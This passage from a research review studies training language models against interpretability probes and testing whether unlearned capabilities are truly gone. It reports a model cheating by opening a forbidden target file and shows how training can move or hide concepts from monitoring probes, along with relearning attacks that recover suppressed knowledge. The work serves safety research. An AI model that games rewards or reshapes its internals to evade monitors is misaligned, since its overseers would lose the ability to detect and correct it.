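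Some concepts occupy several directions from the start. Fel and colleagues trained a classifier to detect collapsed lungs from 1,152 chest X-rays in which all patients with the condition, and no others, had a chest drain, a tube used to treat it. They tested it on four groups of patients, with and without a collapsed lung and with and without a drain. Accuracy on the worst group was 33.3% after ordinary training and 56.0% after training on balanced data. A language model picked out features that looked like tubes or other irrelevant cues, and the researchers used these to estimate which directions to penalise. Penalising eight directions worked better than penalising one, and several versions matched or beat training on balanced data. Each group had only 25 test patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four points.

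### Disappearing from the layer

The classifier can also satisfy a penalty by no longer representing the concept in that layer at all. To distinguish removal from movement, Fel and colleagues measured probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random image with a water background higher than one with a land background. Guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUROC of 1.

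The penalties acted on the vision model's last layer, and all the model's weights were free to change. With the simple gradient penalty, the original probe still had an AUROC near 1, so the classifier had learned to ignore the background even though the probe could still detect it easily. The penalties that produced the most accurate classifiers brought the original probe close to chance. A newly trained nonlinear probe also failed, which suggests that the information was gone from the layer.

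The difference comes from the formulas. The simple penalty falls only when the upper part becomes less sensitive to the background. Gradient × Input multiplies that sensitivity by the amount of background in the activation, so training can reduce either factor. The researchers point out that blocking the gradient through the second factor prevents training from lowering the penalty by reducing the amount of background.

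Erasing a concept from a bird classifier is harmless, but a chatbot that lost the concept of harm could no longer recognise harmful requests.

### Surviving in a nonlinear form

A linear probe can fail even though the layer still contains the concept. Suppose one entry of an activation is +1.5 or −1.5, equally often, when the concept is present, and +0.5 or −0.5, equally often, when it is absent. A linear probe can only rescale and shift the entry, so it scores an input with the concept above an input without it exactly half the time. Its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. But the square of the entry is 2.25 when the concept is present and 0.25 when it is absent, so a probe that can compute squares is always right.

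The next layer of the network can do something similar. A common type of neuron, the ReLU, passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero. If one such neuron receives the entry and another receives its negative, their outputs add up to 1.5 or 0.5, so an ordinary linear probe can read the concept again.

Fel and colleagues observed this pattern when they used LEACE, a method for deleting concepts, on the ninth layer of the vision model during fine-tuning. LEACE makes the average activation the same for water and land, which removes everything a linear probe can use. At that layer, the original probe's AUROC fell to 0.44 and a new linear probe reached only 0.59, but nonlinear probes stayed above 0.98. The activations for the two backgrounds still differed in which entries tended to rise and fall together. Two layers later, the linear probes worked again. With the reliance penalties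 at the same layer as LEACE, the original probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above.

They reproduced the effect in a toy network with one ReLU layer below the projection and one above it. They re-estimated the projection at different intervals and measured how well probes could predict the unwanted feature, using $R^2$, the share of the feature's variance that a probe explains. At the end, they deleted the feature's linear encoding once more and then measured the network's accuracy. The best possible accuracy was 80.6% with the unwanted feature and 65.2% without it.

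| | Updating every 20 steps or more | Updating every 10 steps or less |
|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ of a linear probe | 0.90–0.93 | At most 0.014 |
| Accuracy after a final deletion | About 50% | 80% |

With slow updates, the network had time to rebuild a linear encoding of the unwanted feature. This encoding overlapped with the legitimate features, so deleting it lowered accuracy below what the network could have reached with the legitimate features alone. With fast updates, a linear probe could barely detect the unwanted feature, but a nonlinear probe could predict it with an $R^2$ of 0.99, and the network was still using it nearly as well as possible.

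Re-estimating the direction often helped in Waterbirds but produced a nonlinear encoding in the toy network. The interventions differed, since the toy network's projection deleted the direction while the Waterbirds penalty acted only on how the classifier used it. The toy result also comes from a single run.

A nonlinear encoding affects the output only if later layers can decode it. Removing the upper ReLU layer reduced the model's accuracy to 50%, even though a nonlinear probe could still read the feature. Finding a feature with a probe therefore doesn't show that the model can use it.

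### Five levels of monitoring

These results mean that "the concept is gone" can refer to quite different situations. Fel and colleagues propose five levels of monitoring, each allowing the developer to change more of the original probe:

| Level | What the developer uses | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original linear probe | A concept that has stayed readable where it was |
| 2 | A new linear probe on the same layer | A concept that has moved to another direction |
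| 3 | A new nonlinear probe on the same layer | A concept that has lost its linear encoding |
| 4 | A probe on another layer | A concept that a later layer has decoded |
| 5 | A separate model that reads the input or output | A concept visible in the text or image itself |

The fifth level doesn't show what the trained model represents. A separate model can detect that a job application mentions gender, but not whether the trained model's score depends on gender.

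In Elazar and Goldberg's experiment on tweets, a new classifier found what the adversary had missed, which shows why one level isn't enough. In Fel and colleagues' larger experiments, new linear probes recovered the concept in most cases. But fitting a new probe requires labelled examples of the concept, so it helps only with behaviour that the developer already knows to look for.

### Sycophancy that no single example shows

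Their first language-model experiment dealt with sycophancy in OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. One stage of its post-training is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Most of the preferred answers came from a large Qwen3 model that is more than ten times as sycophantic as the small Qwen3 model behind most of the rejected ones. But a language-model judge labelled less than 1% of the data as sycophantic, with more cases among the rejected answers than the preferred ones.

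DPO still made OLMo more sycophantic. The test was to ask a factual question, tell the model its answer was wrong, and count how often it changed its answer. Removing the 30,000 pairs that most strongly activated a sycophancy probe reduced the sycophancy only slightly. Neither inoculation prompting nor subtracting a sycophancy score from the reward did better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy by making the model learn less of everything.

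The Gradient × Input penalty kept sycophancy at its pre-DPO level and preserved nearly all the benchmark gains. It also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Several other reliance penalties, including Shuffle, failed, so penalizing reliance is less dependable than the Gradient × Input result suggests. Preventative steering had moderate success.

After training with the penalty, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a new linear probe still performed perfectly. The sycophancy direction had moved a little but was still easy to find.

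Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, had more success with the methods that failed here. They regard data filtering, inoculation prompting, steering and changes to the reward as different ways of "explaining away" a concept. In theory, the best model under a reward $r$ gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

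where $\pi_0$ is the model before training and $\beta$ controls how far it may change. If the reward is a sum of contributions from different concepts, a developer can subtract the unwanted contribution. A prompt or steering vector can instead supply that contribution in advance. Either way, the data no longer rewards the model for learning the concept, so there should be less pressure to re-encode it.

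Fel and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B by rewriting 5% of the data to teach traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence. All four methods substantially reduced the traits compared with ordinary DPO, although filtering individual tokens was less reliable for traits spread over a whole answer. These traits were visible in individual examples, but Fel and colleagues suspect that their sycophancy data had no such signal for most of the methods to explain away.

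### What happens when a probe sets the reward

In reinforcement learning, a developer can use a probe's score to train the model in two ways. One is to subtract the score from the reward, so that training makes high-scoring answers less likely. The other is to let the gradient run through the probe into the activations it takes as input, so that training also lowers the score of the same text. The second method can lower the score by changing how the model represents the text, even if the model keeps writing the same things.

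Fel and colleagues compared the two while training Qwen3.5-9B on a number game. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, but the prompt gave only an interval containing the target. The exact target was in a file that the model was told not to open. Under ordinary training, the model went from opening the file in about 15% of attempts to opening it in 100% within ten updates.

Penalising the internal signal for forbidden actions nearly eliminated cheating, however training used the signal's score. By the end, 96% to 98% of attempts were honest solutions. Discarding every attempt that involved cheating worked in only one of three runs.

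The researchers ran recorded attempts from the starting model through each trained model and measured how accurately the original probe recognised forbidden actions. When gradients ran through the probe, its accuracy fell from 98% to 57% after 150 updates (guessing gives 50%). When the score only affected the reward, accuracy stayed between 87% and 90%. A new linear probe reached 97% to 98% in every case.

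The good behaviour also carried over to chess puzzles whose solutions were in another forbidden file. The starting model opened that file in 30% of attempts, the model with ordinary training in 99%, and the penalised models in at most 0.4%.

Honesty was fairly easy in the number game because the target was always the lowest number in the interval, so a model could learn this pattern and earn the full reward without opening the file. The recorded attempts are also a limited test of monitoring. They can be used to check whether the trained model still represents the old kind of cheating, but not whether the probe would catch a new kind.

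### Keeping the reader frozen

Another option is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the model. The copy reads the answers that the model being trained has written, and the probe scores the copy's activations. Changes in how the model being trained represents harm then don't affect the score, so that model can earn a better reward only by writing different text.

Fel and colleagues tested this by training Mistral-7B-Instruct to avoid harmful answers. These are the results for the checkpoints they selected, which had to answer at least 80% of one set of safe questions:

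| | Harmfulness (0–1) | Safe questions answered | Other safe questions answered | AUROC of the original probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 98% | 91% | 0.87 |
| Gradient through the probe | 0.16 | 98% | 91% | 0.64 |
| Reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 80% | 67% | 0.84 |

The frozen reader reduced harmfulness further and left the original probe mostly intact. It also made the model refuse a third of the safe questions that the researchers hadn't used to select the checkpoint. On a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct whose refusals had been disabled, the frozen reader had a similar effect on harmfulness but caused fewer needless refusals. The researchers ran each setting once.

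To check that the gradient through the probe caused the damage, they added that gradient to a training run that used the frozen copy. In Mistral, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.67. After 400 updates with the gradient through the probe, its AUROC was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. New linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87 across the network, and nonlinear probes improved on this by only 0.02 to 0.04. The concept had moved but had not taken on the nonlinear form seen in the toy network.

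With the frozen reader, the harm direction in Mistral rotated by about 50 degrees, but the original probe still worked, so rotation alone did not make it fail. With longer training, the frozen reader's scores no longer reflected the model's behaviour well, because the model got them by writing long moralising passages or repeating refusals.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, had earlier used a frozen reader to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B-IT. One set of probes flagged factual claims that were probably false, and the model then kept, retracted or corrected each one. A second set of probes, run on a frozen copy of the starting model, rewarded good retractions and corrections. The probes replaced most of the expensive fact-checking by a larger model with web search, which the researchers needed only to produce training labels.

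The finished system hallucinated 58% less than the original model. Most of this reduction came from using the probes and corrections while the system ran. Only 10 percentage points came from the trained model itself making fewer false claims.

The reward probes also worked on the trained model's own activations, so Prasad and colleagues could use them to choose the best of 32 proposed corrections. Goodfire calls this surprising and says the approach kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning.

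Some evidence also suggests that training can remove redundant encodings. *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations* (2026) reports that if a feature is always available at one fixed place in the network, training gradually erodes the model's other encodings of it. This is nearly the opposite of the result in the projection experiments, where removing a useful feature caused the network to build another copy.

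### Should developers train on a model's internals at all?

Critics call training a model against a detector of bad thoughts "the most forbidden technique". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, made the basic argument in 2022. He argued that such training leads to fewer bad thoughts, but also to bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In his words, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, quotes this in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) and agrees with it for straightforward versions of such training for language models.

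The critics want to keep a model's internals out of training so that examining them remains an independent test. If a developer trains only on behaviour and the model learns to behave well for bad reasons, inspecting its internals might reveal this. But if the developer has already trained on the internals and finds nothing wrong, the training may have either fixed the problem or hidden it.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who worked on CAFT, defended the research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). All training optimises for an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wants, and he sees no fundamental reason why that should be acceptable for behaviour but forbidden for internals. Some goals may be easier to specify using internals, such as that a model shouldn't do the right thing only because it knows someone is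 watching. He also doubts that current interpretability tools are reliable enough to serve as the test that critics want to protect. He thinks researchers should find out what these methods do, but doesn't claim that developers should use them on the most advanced models.

In the comments, one critic replied that the burden of proof is reversed in practice, because companies will use a technique that seems to stop reward hacking unless somebody has shown that it hides the problem. Nanda answered that outside researchers could test for this, and that interpretability includes many tools, which need not all fail together.

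Much of the defence rests on a principle Goodfire calls "not fighting backprop". If a model can fit the training data only by using the unwanted concept, training will eventually get around the intervention. Nanda argues that if the data also allows a better solution, the intervention only has to make the bad solution harder to reach than the good one. Fel and colleagues' formula supports this, since the pressure to rebuild a concept disappears once other features explain the right answer. In most of their successful experiments, the data allowed a better solution, such as using the bird in Waterbirds or solving the number game honestly.

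A critic in the forum discussion *goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026) objected that choosing which concepts a gradient may teach would help only if developers could interpret all of them correctly. Otherwise, the critic argued, training pressure would go into the parts nobody understands. The toy network with frequent updates behaved much like this when judged by linear probes alone, but a nonlinear probe could still read the result.

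Nanda shares some of this worry. He is more concerned about methods that keep retraining the probe, because these may teach the model to have no representation that a probe can read. With a fixed probe, he expects developers could probably train a new one afterwards. The evidence so far is mixed. Frequent probe updates did make linear probes fail in the toy network. In the harmfulness experiments, however, using a regularly retrained probe damaged the original probe about as much as using a fixed one, and a new linear probe recovered the concept in both cases.

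People also disagreed about whether using a probe only as a reward is safer than training with a gradient through it. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026), a forum post, argues that it is. If an accurate probe gives 16 of 32 attempts a good score, nearly all 16 will show good behaviour, so training will mostly reinforce good behaviour. A gradient through the probe can instead improve the score with a small change to the activations, which is much easier than changing a complicated behaviour. A commenter on Nanda's post expected the opposite, because reinforcement learning might teach a model to avoid triggering probes in general, whereas a gradient would break only the probe it ran through. Fel and colleagues' experiments suggest that using the probe only as a reward is safer, at least for the original probe and over a few hundred updates.

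Byrnes proposes a stricter separation, based on the idea that the brain stores beliefs and desires in different places and updates them differently. If a probe read only the beliefs and its reward changed only the desires, training would not directly change the representation the probe depends on. A reader suggested using gradient routing to apply rewards from a probe only to the parameters responsible for desires, but added that such parameters may not exist. Byrnes later noted that even this wouldn't be fully safe, because a deception the probe happened to miss would still earn a reward, and the system would learn to repeat it.

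Goodfire has a financial stake in the answer. It announced its work on shaping training when it raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation, according to *Don't Fight Backprop*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with two of its leaders. The company also employs the people who ran the main experiments on whether such training is safe. They report the failures of their own probes in detail and say nobody yet knows whether the mostly favourable results will hold for the largest models and training runs.

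Goodfire suggests guiding training with one set of tools and reserving a different set for testing. Fast tools such as sparse autoencoders would guide training, and slower, more powerful ones would examine the finished model. The company concedes that many tools rely on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts, which limits how independent the test could be. Testing with the same kind of tool on a different layer may not be enough. When Fel and colleagues trained through a probe on layer 19, the original probes on other layers, from about layer 6 upwards, also became less accurate.

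## How could anyone check that a capability is gone and not just moved?

Keeping some tools back for testing, as Goodfire suggests, only helps if the tests can tell missing knowledge from hidden knowledge. Suppose a developer ablates a model's virology neurons and announces that the model no longer knows virology. This could mean three different things:

- The performance claim: the model does badly on virology.
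- The absence claim: the remaining weights don't contain the knowledge.
- The cost claim: nobody can restore the capability cheaply.

A model that has only learned to avoid the word "virus" may satisfy only the performance claim. A model that never saw a virology paper also satisfies the absence claim, but someone with enough papers could still teach it the subject, perhaps easily. A developer can make weights hard to fine-tune while leaving the knowledge in them, which supports the cost claim but not the absence claim.

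Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give the absence claim a precise meaning. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after removal. The knowledge is absent if

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

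where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the right answer had been 1949, training and removal would have produced the same range of possible weights. The definition doesn't apply to facts that a model could work out from its other knowledge.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large network, so all the evidence is indirect. These are the claims that each test bears on most directly:

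| Claim | Tests |
|---|---|
| Performance | Loss after ablation; questions in new formats and settings |
| Absence | Comparison with a model that never saw the data; retraining on some facts and testing on others; new probes |
| Cost | Relearning tests; supplying the knowledge in the prompt |

### Loss after ablation

The easiest test is to measure the loss on the subject after ablation, but an average loss can mislead. Suppose the average loss on a 100-token passage rises from 2 to 3 after ablation. Every token may have become slightly harder to predict, or 95 tokens may have stayed at 2 while the other five rose to 22, where the model gives each a probability of less than one in a billion. In the second case, the model may have lost only the ability to predict a few words.

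This is why Shilov and colleagues recalibrated each token's score before measuring the loss. If ablation makes "virus" a hundred times less likely in every context, the model may still assign it a higher probability in a virology paper than in a recipe, and recalibration makes that remaining knowledge show up in the loss.

They also looked at the loss on individual tokens, and took a moderate rise across much of the biology text as a sign of thorough removal. Roland and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern with GRAM. Ablating a module mainly raised the loss on a small number of tokens specific to its subject, which they took as a sign that the module held specialised knowledge. Both readings are reasonable, so how the rise is spread across tokens is weak evidence of whether the removal worked. A better test is to compare the ablated model with one trained without the subject. If the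 removal worked, both should do worse on roughly the same tokens, by roughly the same amount.

### Two models with the same outputs

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes comparison with a model retrained without the data as the gold standard, but as infeasible for modern language models. Researchers who study pretraining methods can often make this comparison, because they train small models from scratch anyway. The tests of SGTM, GRAM and NULLs all included a model trained without the data.

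But an ablated model could match the retrained model's outputs and still contain hidden knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using 100-million-parameter models. They pretrained one model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another, the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's next-token probabilities on both languages, until the difference was close to zero. They also trained a third model from random weights to imitate the oracle in the same way.

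All three models behaved almost identically, so no test of their outputs on this kind of text could have told them apart. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned each on Korean for 500 steps, at several learning rates. At every learning rate, the model that had previously learned Korean picked it up much faster than the oracle. The one that started from random weights learned it at about the oracle's speed. The result was the same when the task was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

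The models were equally good at predicting text, so general damage can't easily explain the difference. The bilingual model satisfied the performance claim about as well as any model could, but its weights still contained something that made Korean easier to learn.

The third model also suggests a remedy. Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning to a model, then trained a new network from random weights to imitate it. This is distillation, and it passed on the wanted behaviour while leaving most of the hidden capability behind. A cheaper version, called UNDO, starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

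$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ determines how much of the old network survives. Higher values of $\alpha$ made relearning slower but required more training to repair the model. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computation. The results were less impressive on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model, where the score on MMLU fell by 4.88% on average. Lee and colleagues suspect that they had distilled it on too little text.

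A filtered model is a flawed baseline when the labels are incomplete, because it has learned from whatever the filter missed. A developer could instead use distillation, training a fresh network to imitate the ablated model and then comparing how fast the two relearn virology. If the ablated model relearns it much faster, its weights probably contain virology that doesn't show in its outputs. Equal speeds wouldn't prove the virology is gone, because the imitator may have learned whatever was still visible in the outputs, so this comparison can't replace the others.

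### Does fast relearning mean the knowledge was there?

A relearning test directly measures how much training one attacker would need to recover a capability. It is harder to use as evidence that the capability is gone. Deeb and Roger point out that these tests often lack a reliable baseline for judging whether recovery after, say, 200 steps is fast or slow. Fine-tuning on virology also teaches the model new virology, so the final score mixes old knowledge with new.

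One way to check is to retrain the model on some of the forgotten facts and test it on others. Researchers applied unlearning to 785 facts, chosen so that knowing some wouldn't help anyone guess the rest. They then fine-tuned the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on the remaining 157. If the model got those right, the knowledge must still have been in its weights. Retraining can expose this knowledge because many unlearning methods hide all the facts in a similar way, so undoing this for some tends to undo it for the rest.

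Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, including RMU, mainly on Llama 3 8B. The facts to be unlearned included the years of major 20th-century events and sets drawn from MMLU and WMDP. They used ordinary sentences for unlearning, then multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing. On every set of facts the model had learned in pretraining, its accuracy on facts left out of the retraining recovered to at least 88% of that of the original model given the same retraining.

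That figure makes no allowance for guessing. If the original model scored 70% on questions with four options, the unlearned model would score about 62% after retraining, while guessing alone would give 25%. Retraining would therefore have restored about 81% of the original model's advantage over guessing. That is still most of the advantage, so the unlearning methods had hidden far more than they had removed.

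Deeb and Roger also checked that their test can find hidden knowledge in a model known to contain it. They taught a model invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers. Then they froze those layers and trained the second half to suppress some of the birthdays while keeping others. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same kind of retraining, so learning some birthdays gave little help with the others.

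The method can fail if the model stores each hidden fact in a different place, because uncovering one wouldn't then uncover the others. It also needs separate facts, and a skill such as programming is hard to divide into two halves where practising one doesn't improve the other.

Even facts that look independent may be related. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on multiple-choice questions about invented authors, then asked it about other invented authors. The model predates the dataset, so it couldn't have known any of the answers. Its accuracy on the new authors still rose significantly, presumably because the questions contained patterns that gave away some answers. Any test that retrains a model on some facts and then asks about others therefore needs a comparison model that never learned any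 of them, to measure how much the retraining alone raises accuracy.

The relearning tests on GRAM and NULLs also measured the loss on text outside the fine-tuning data. But two virology papers have far more in common than two unrelated birthdays, so those tests mostly measure how quickly the model regains knowledge of the subject as a whole. They are good evidence of how much fine-tuning it takes to restore that knowledge, but weaker evidence of whether it was gone.

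### Telling recovery from new learning

Another approach is to measure how much information the model absorbs while its performance improves. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define the excess description length of a fine-tuning run on $n$ examples as

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i \; - \; n\,L_{\text{test}},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples.

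For example, suppose two models both start with a loss of 2.0 and reach a test loss of 0.5 after training on four examples. The first model's losses on those examples are 2.0, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 3.6, so its EDL is 3.6 − 4 × 0.5 = 1.6. The second model's losses are 2.0, 1.7, 1.3 and 0.8, so its EDL is 5.8 − 4 × 0.5 = 3.8. The second model had to learn more than twice as much from the data to reach the same test loss. The first model's loss fell almost to its final level after one example, as if it already had the skill and only had to learn that the task called for it.

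Donoway and colleagues expect a model that already has a capability to absorb less from each further example as the dataset grows. A model that has to learn many separate pieces may absorb more per example at first, because the pieces become useful only once most of them are in place. In experiments they summarise, first teaching a model multiplication in a different notation cut the information it later needed by a factor of about 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* likewise reports that bringing out an existing capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one.

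This measure could help test ablated models. If a filtered model absorbs a lot of information while learning virology and the ablated model reaches the same level with very little, the ablated model probably still had some of the knowledge. Models learn the format of an answer quickly, which can look like the return of a hidden skill, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. The measure also depends on the optimiser and learning rate, which should be the same for both models.

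A stricter version limits how much the attacker can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close as much as half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. A hundred 32-bit numbers hold at most 400 bytes, far too little to store a virology course. If an ablated model recovered its knowledge of virology after such a small change, most of that knowledge must have been in its other weights. A failure to recover would be less conclusive, because the knowledge might only have needed a larger change to reach.

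### Damaged models relearn slowly

Relearning speed also depends on how well the model works overall. If ablation has damaged the network, retraining has to repair ordinary language processing as well as teach virology, and the delay looks like successful removal.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) show in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* that damage to a model can hide knowledge it still has. They applied a series of unlearning requests to existing models. Under some settings, performance collapsed on both the targeted material and everything else, then returned fully after brief fine-tuning. Adversarial prompts and worked examples in the prompt had failed to bring the knowledge back, because they can't repair a damaged network, so a tester who relied on prompts would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

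The usual control, which Shilov and colleagues applied to SGTM, is to fine-tune the filtered model from an earlier checkpoint whose general loss matches the ablated model's. But equal loss doesn't guarantee an equal ability to learn, because the two models could reach that loss for different reasons. The checkpoint's weights were still changing quickly, while the ablated model had finished training and then lost some of its neurons.

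A developer could also measure learning speed directly by teaching both models a subject that neither has seen, such as an invented language. Suppose both models take 300 steps to learn virology, but the filtered model learns the invented language in 300 steps and the ablated model takes 400. The ablated model is then slower to learn in general. Without that slowdown, it might have learned virology in 300 × 300/400 = 225 steps, which suggests that it still had some knowledge of virology. This correction is rough because it assumes that the damage slows all learning in the same proportion.

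### How strong is the attacker?

A relearning test can give completely different results depending on the data used. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which RMU lowered a model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on just five examples from the retain data, with none of the forgotten material, brought accuracy back up to 62.4%.

Jin and colleagues ran their relearning tests with only retain data, and passing that kind of test proves little. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compared fine-tuning on retain data, on forget data and on a mixture of the two, and found that the mixture recovered the most for every unlearning method. Some models seemed robust when the attacker had only retain data, but recovered most of the forgotten content once the attacker also had some forget data.

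Feng and colleagues found that relearning tended to take fewer examples when the examples were in the same format as the data used for unlearning. An attacker who knows how the developer removed the knowledge therefore has an advantage, so a tester should have the same information.

Testing at a single learning rate is not enough either. Deeb and Roger recovered hidden knowledge from a model built to resist fine-tuning after searching more widely over learning rates and training lengths. Lee and colleagues report the attacker's best result over several learning rates. *TamperBench* (2026) runs 40 trials to tune each attack and reports the worst outcome over all attacks. It measures whether models still refuse harmful requests, not what they know, but the same search would suit tests of knowledge.

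An attacker with unlimited data can teach any capable model any subject, so a relearning result means little unless we know how much data and computation the attacker used. The tests on GRAM used half a million tokens per subject, while SGTM's model took 92 million tokens of biology to recover fully, so the two methods' results aren't comparable. Plotting performance against the attacker's data and computation would allow a comparison.

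### New probes and decoders

A tester can also leave the weights alone and look for the knowledge in the activations. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, 2026) tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers this way. Jang used sparse autoencoders to find middle-layer features specific to a forgotten class, then strengthened those features while the network ran. For most methods, the network often recognised the forgotten class again. Those methods had changed how the network made its final decision but left the earlier features intact.

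Restoring behaviour this way is stronger evidence than reading a concept with a probe, because the network itself has to use the information. A probe can succeed even when the network has no leftover knowledge of the concept. In Cloud and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits, a new decoder could reconstruct 0–4 from an autoencoder that was trained only on 5–9. Researchers should therefore also run the same decoder on a model that never saw the data.

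Probes can miss knowledge too. They read activations, and a fact stored in the weights may not appear there until the model gets the right prompt. Deeb and Roger note that probes perform poorly on models treated with RMU, although other attacks can still extract the knowledge. The five levels of monitoring that Fel and colleagues propose help find a concept that has changed form, but they don't remove this limitation.

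### Questions in a new setting

A model can fail one kind of question and still correctly answer another that depends on the same fact. If a developer has suppressed a model's knowledge of when the World Health Organization was founded, a tester might ask whether a photograph of its staff could date from 1946. Similarly, a model with a high loss on Spanish text is bad at predicting Spanish, but it might still understand enough to summarise a Spanish story in English.

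The result of a multiple-choice test can depend on whether testers score the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability or the answer it writes. Feng and colleagues used an adversarial prompt on an unlearned model and got 53.9% on WMDP's biology questions when scoring by letter probability, but 26.3% when scoring written answers. They recommend reporting results across several formats. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) adds that low multiple-choice accuracy can conceal much wider damage to a model's writing, so testers need open questions to tell whether a model lacks the knowledge or can't write coherently. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests unlearning in AI agents, notes that many methods rest on the assumption that a set of held-out questions is enough to reveal any remaining knowledge.

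An optimised prompt may also supply some of the answers. Feng and colleagues estimate that 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits, slightly more than the 1,430 or so needed to encode 55% of the answers to about 1,300 four-choice questions. They then fine-tuned a model on the test questions, optimised a prompt against it, and gave that prompt to the original model, whose accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. This suggests that the prompt carried some answers, but the original model had not unlearned anything, so the prompt may partly have helped it use what it already knew.

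### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

An attacker can also put the missing material in the prompt, for instance by pasting in a virology paper. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be vulnerable to this, as data filtering is. If the model can then do the dangerous task, anyone who has the paper can easily restore the capability. But this is little evidence about whether training left the capability in the model, because a model never trained on virology can also use information in its prompt.

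If a few hints help the ablated model much more than the filtered model, the ablated model probably still had some of the knowledge. If it does much worse than the filtered model when the prompt contains the full text, it may have learned to avoid the subject. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some unlearned models systematically avoid the forgotten topic even when the prompt supplies the content. Putting the full text in the prompt would be a suitable test for Cloud and colleagues' story model, which wrote about a toy "under a big" and left out the word "tree", because a model that simply hadn't learned about trees should be able to repeat the word from the prompt.

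### A protocol for a pretraining method

A convincing test of a method such as SGTM or GRAM would combine these checks:

1. **Fix the attacker in advance.** State how much data, computation and knowledge of the method the attacker has, and what level of performance would count as failure. Feng and colleagues suggest a similar budget for the information a test may add.
2. **Train the right comparison models.** Besides the routed model, these are an unfiltered model, one trained on perfectly filtered data, one filtered with the same faulty labels as the routed model, and one with the extra neurons but no routing. Perfect filtering requires a subject whose true labels are known. Repeat each run with several random seeds.
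3. **Make the labels fail in realistic ways.** Withhold the label from every document on one branch of the subject, such as plant viruses, or from every document that lacks a list of obvious keywords. Report the results separately for the kind of text that the labels missed, using test questions chosen without the faulty classifier. Run a version with the same number of random errors to show how much the pattern matters.
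4. **Plant invented facts.** Put random facts, such as made-up birthdays, in labelled and unlabelled forget documents. If the model can't beat guessing on them after retraining on the others, this is fairly direct evidence for absence. But Ghosal and colleagues found random strings easier to cut out of a model than natural stories, so planted facts probably underestimate how much ordinary knowledge remains.
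5. **Test performance after ablation.** Recalibrate the loss, compare it token by token with the perfectly filtered model, and ask open questions in several formats, with and without the relevant text in the prompt.
6. **Try to bring the capability back.** Fine-tune on forget data, retain data and a mixture, search over learning rates and optimisers, and report the attacker's best result at each budget. Include the checkpoint with equal general loss and an unrelated subject that no model has seen.
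7. **Check that the tests work.** Include a model with deliberately hidden knowledge, as Deeb and Roger did. If the tests don't expose it, passing them means little.
8. **Repeat the tests on larger models.** Use several sizes and report absolute performance as well as ratios to a baseline. Give the attacker both a fixed number of tokens and a fixed share of the original data, and test again after instruction tuning.

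The existing experiments cover parts of this list. Roland and colleagues tested GRAM up to 5 billion parameters with perfect labels, but tested missing labels only on a much smaller model. Shilov and colleagues measured leakage only up to 64 million parameters. In both studies, the missing labels were random. The most important gap is therefore in steps 2 and 3. These steps also take a lot of compute, because every pattern of errors needs its own pretraining run. For the largest models, a developer might have to run the full set of comparisons at smaller sizes and check whether the trend holds in one or two large runs.

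### What no test can show

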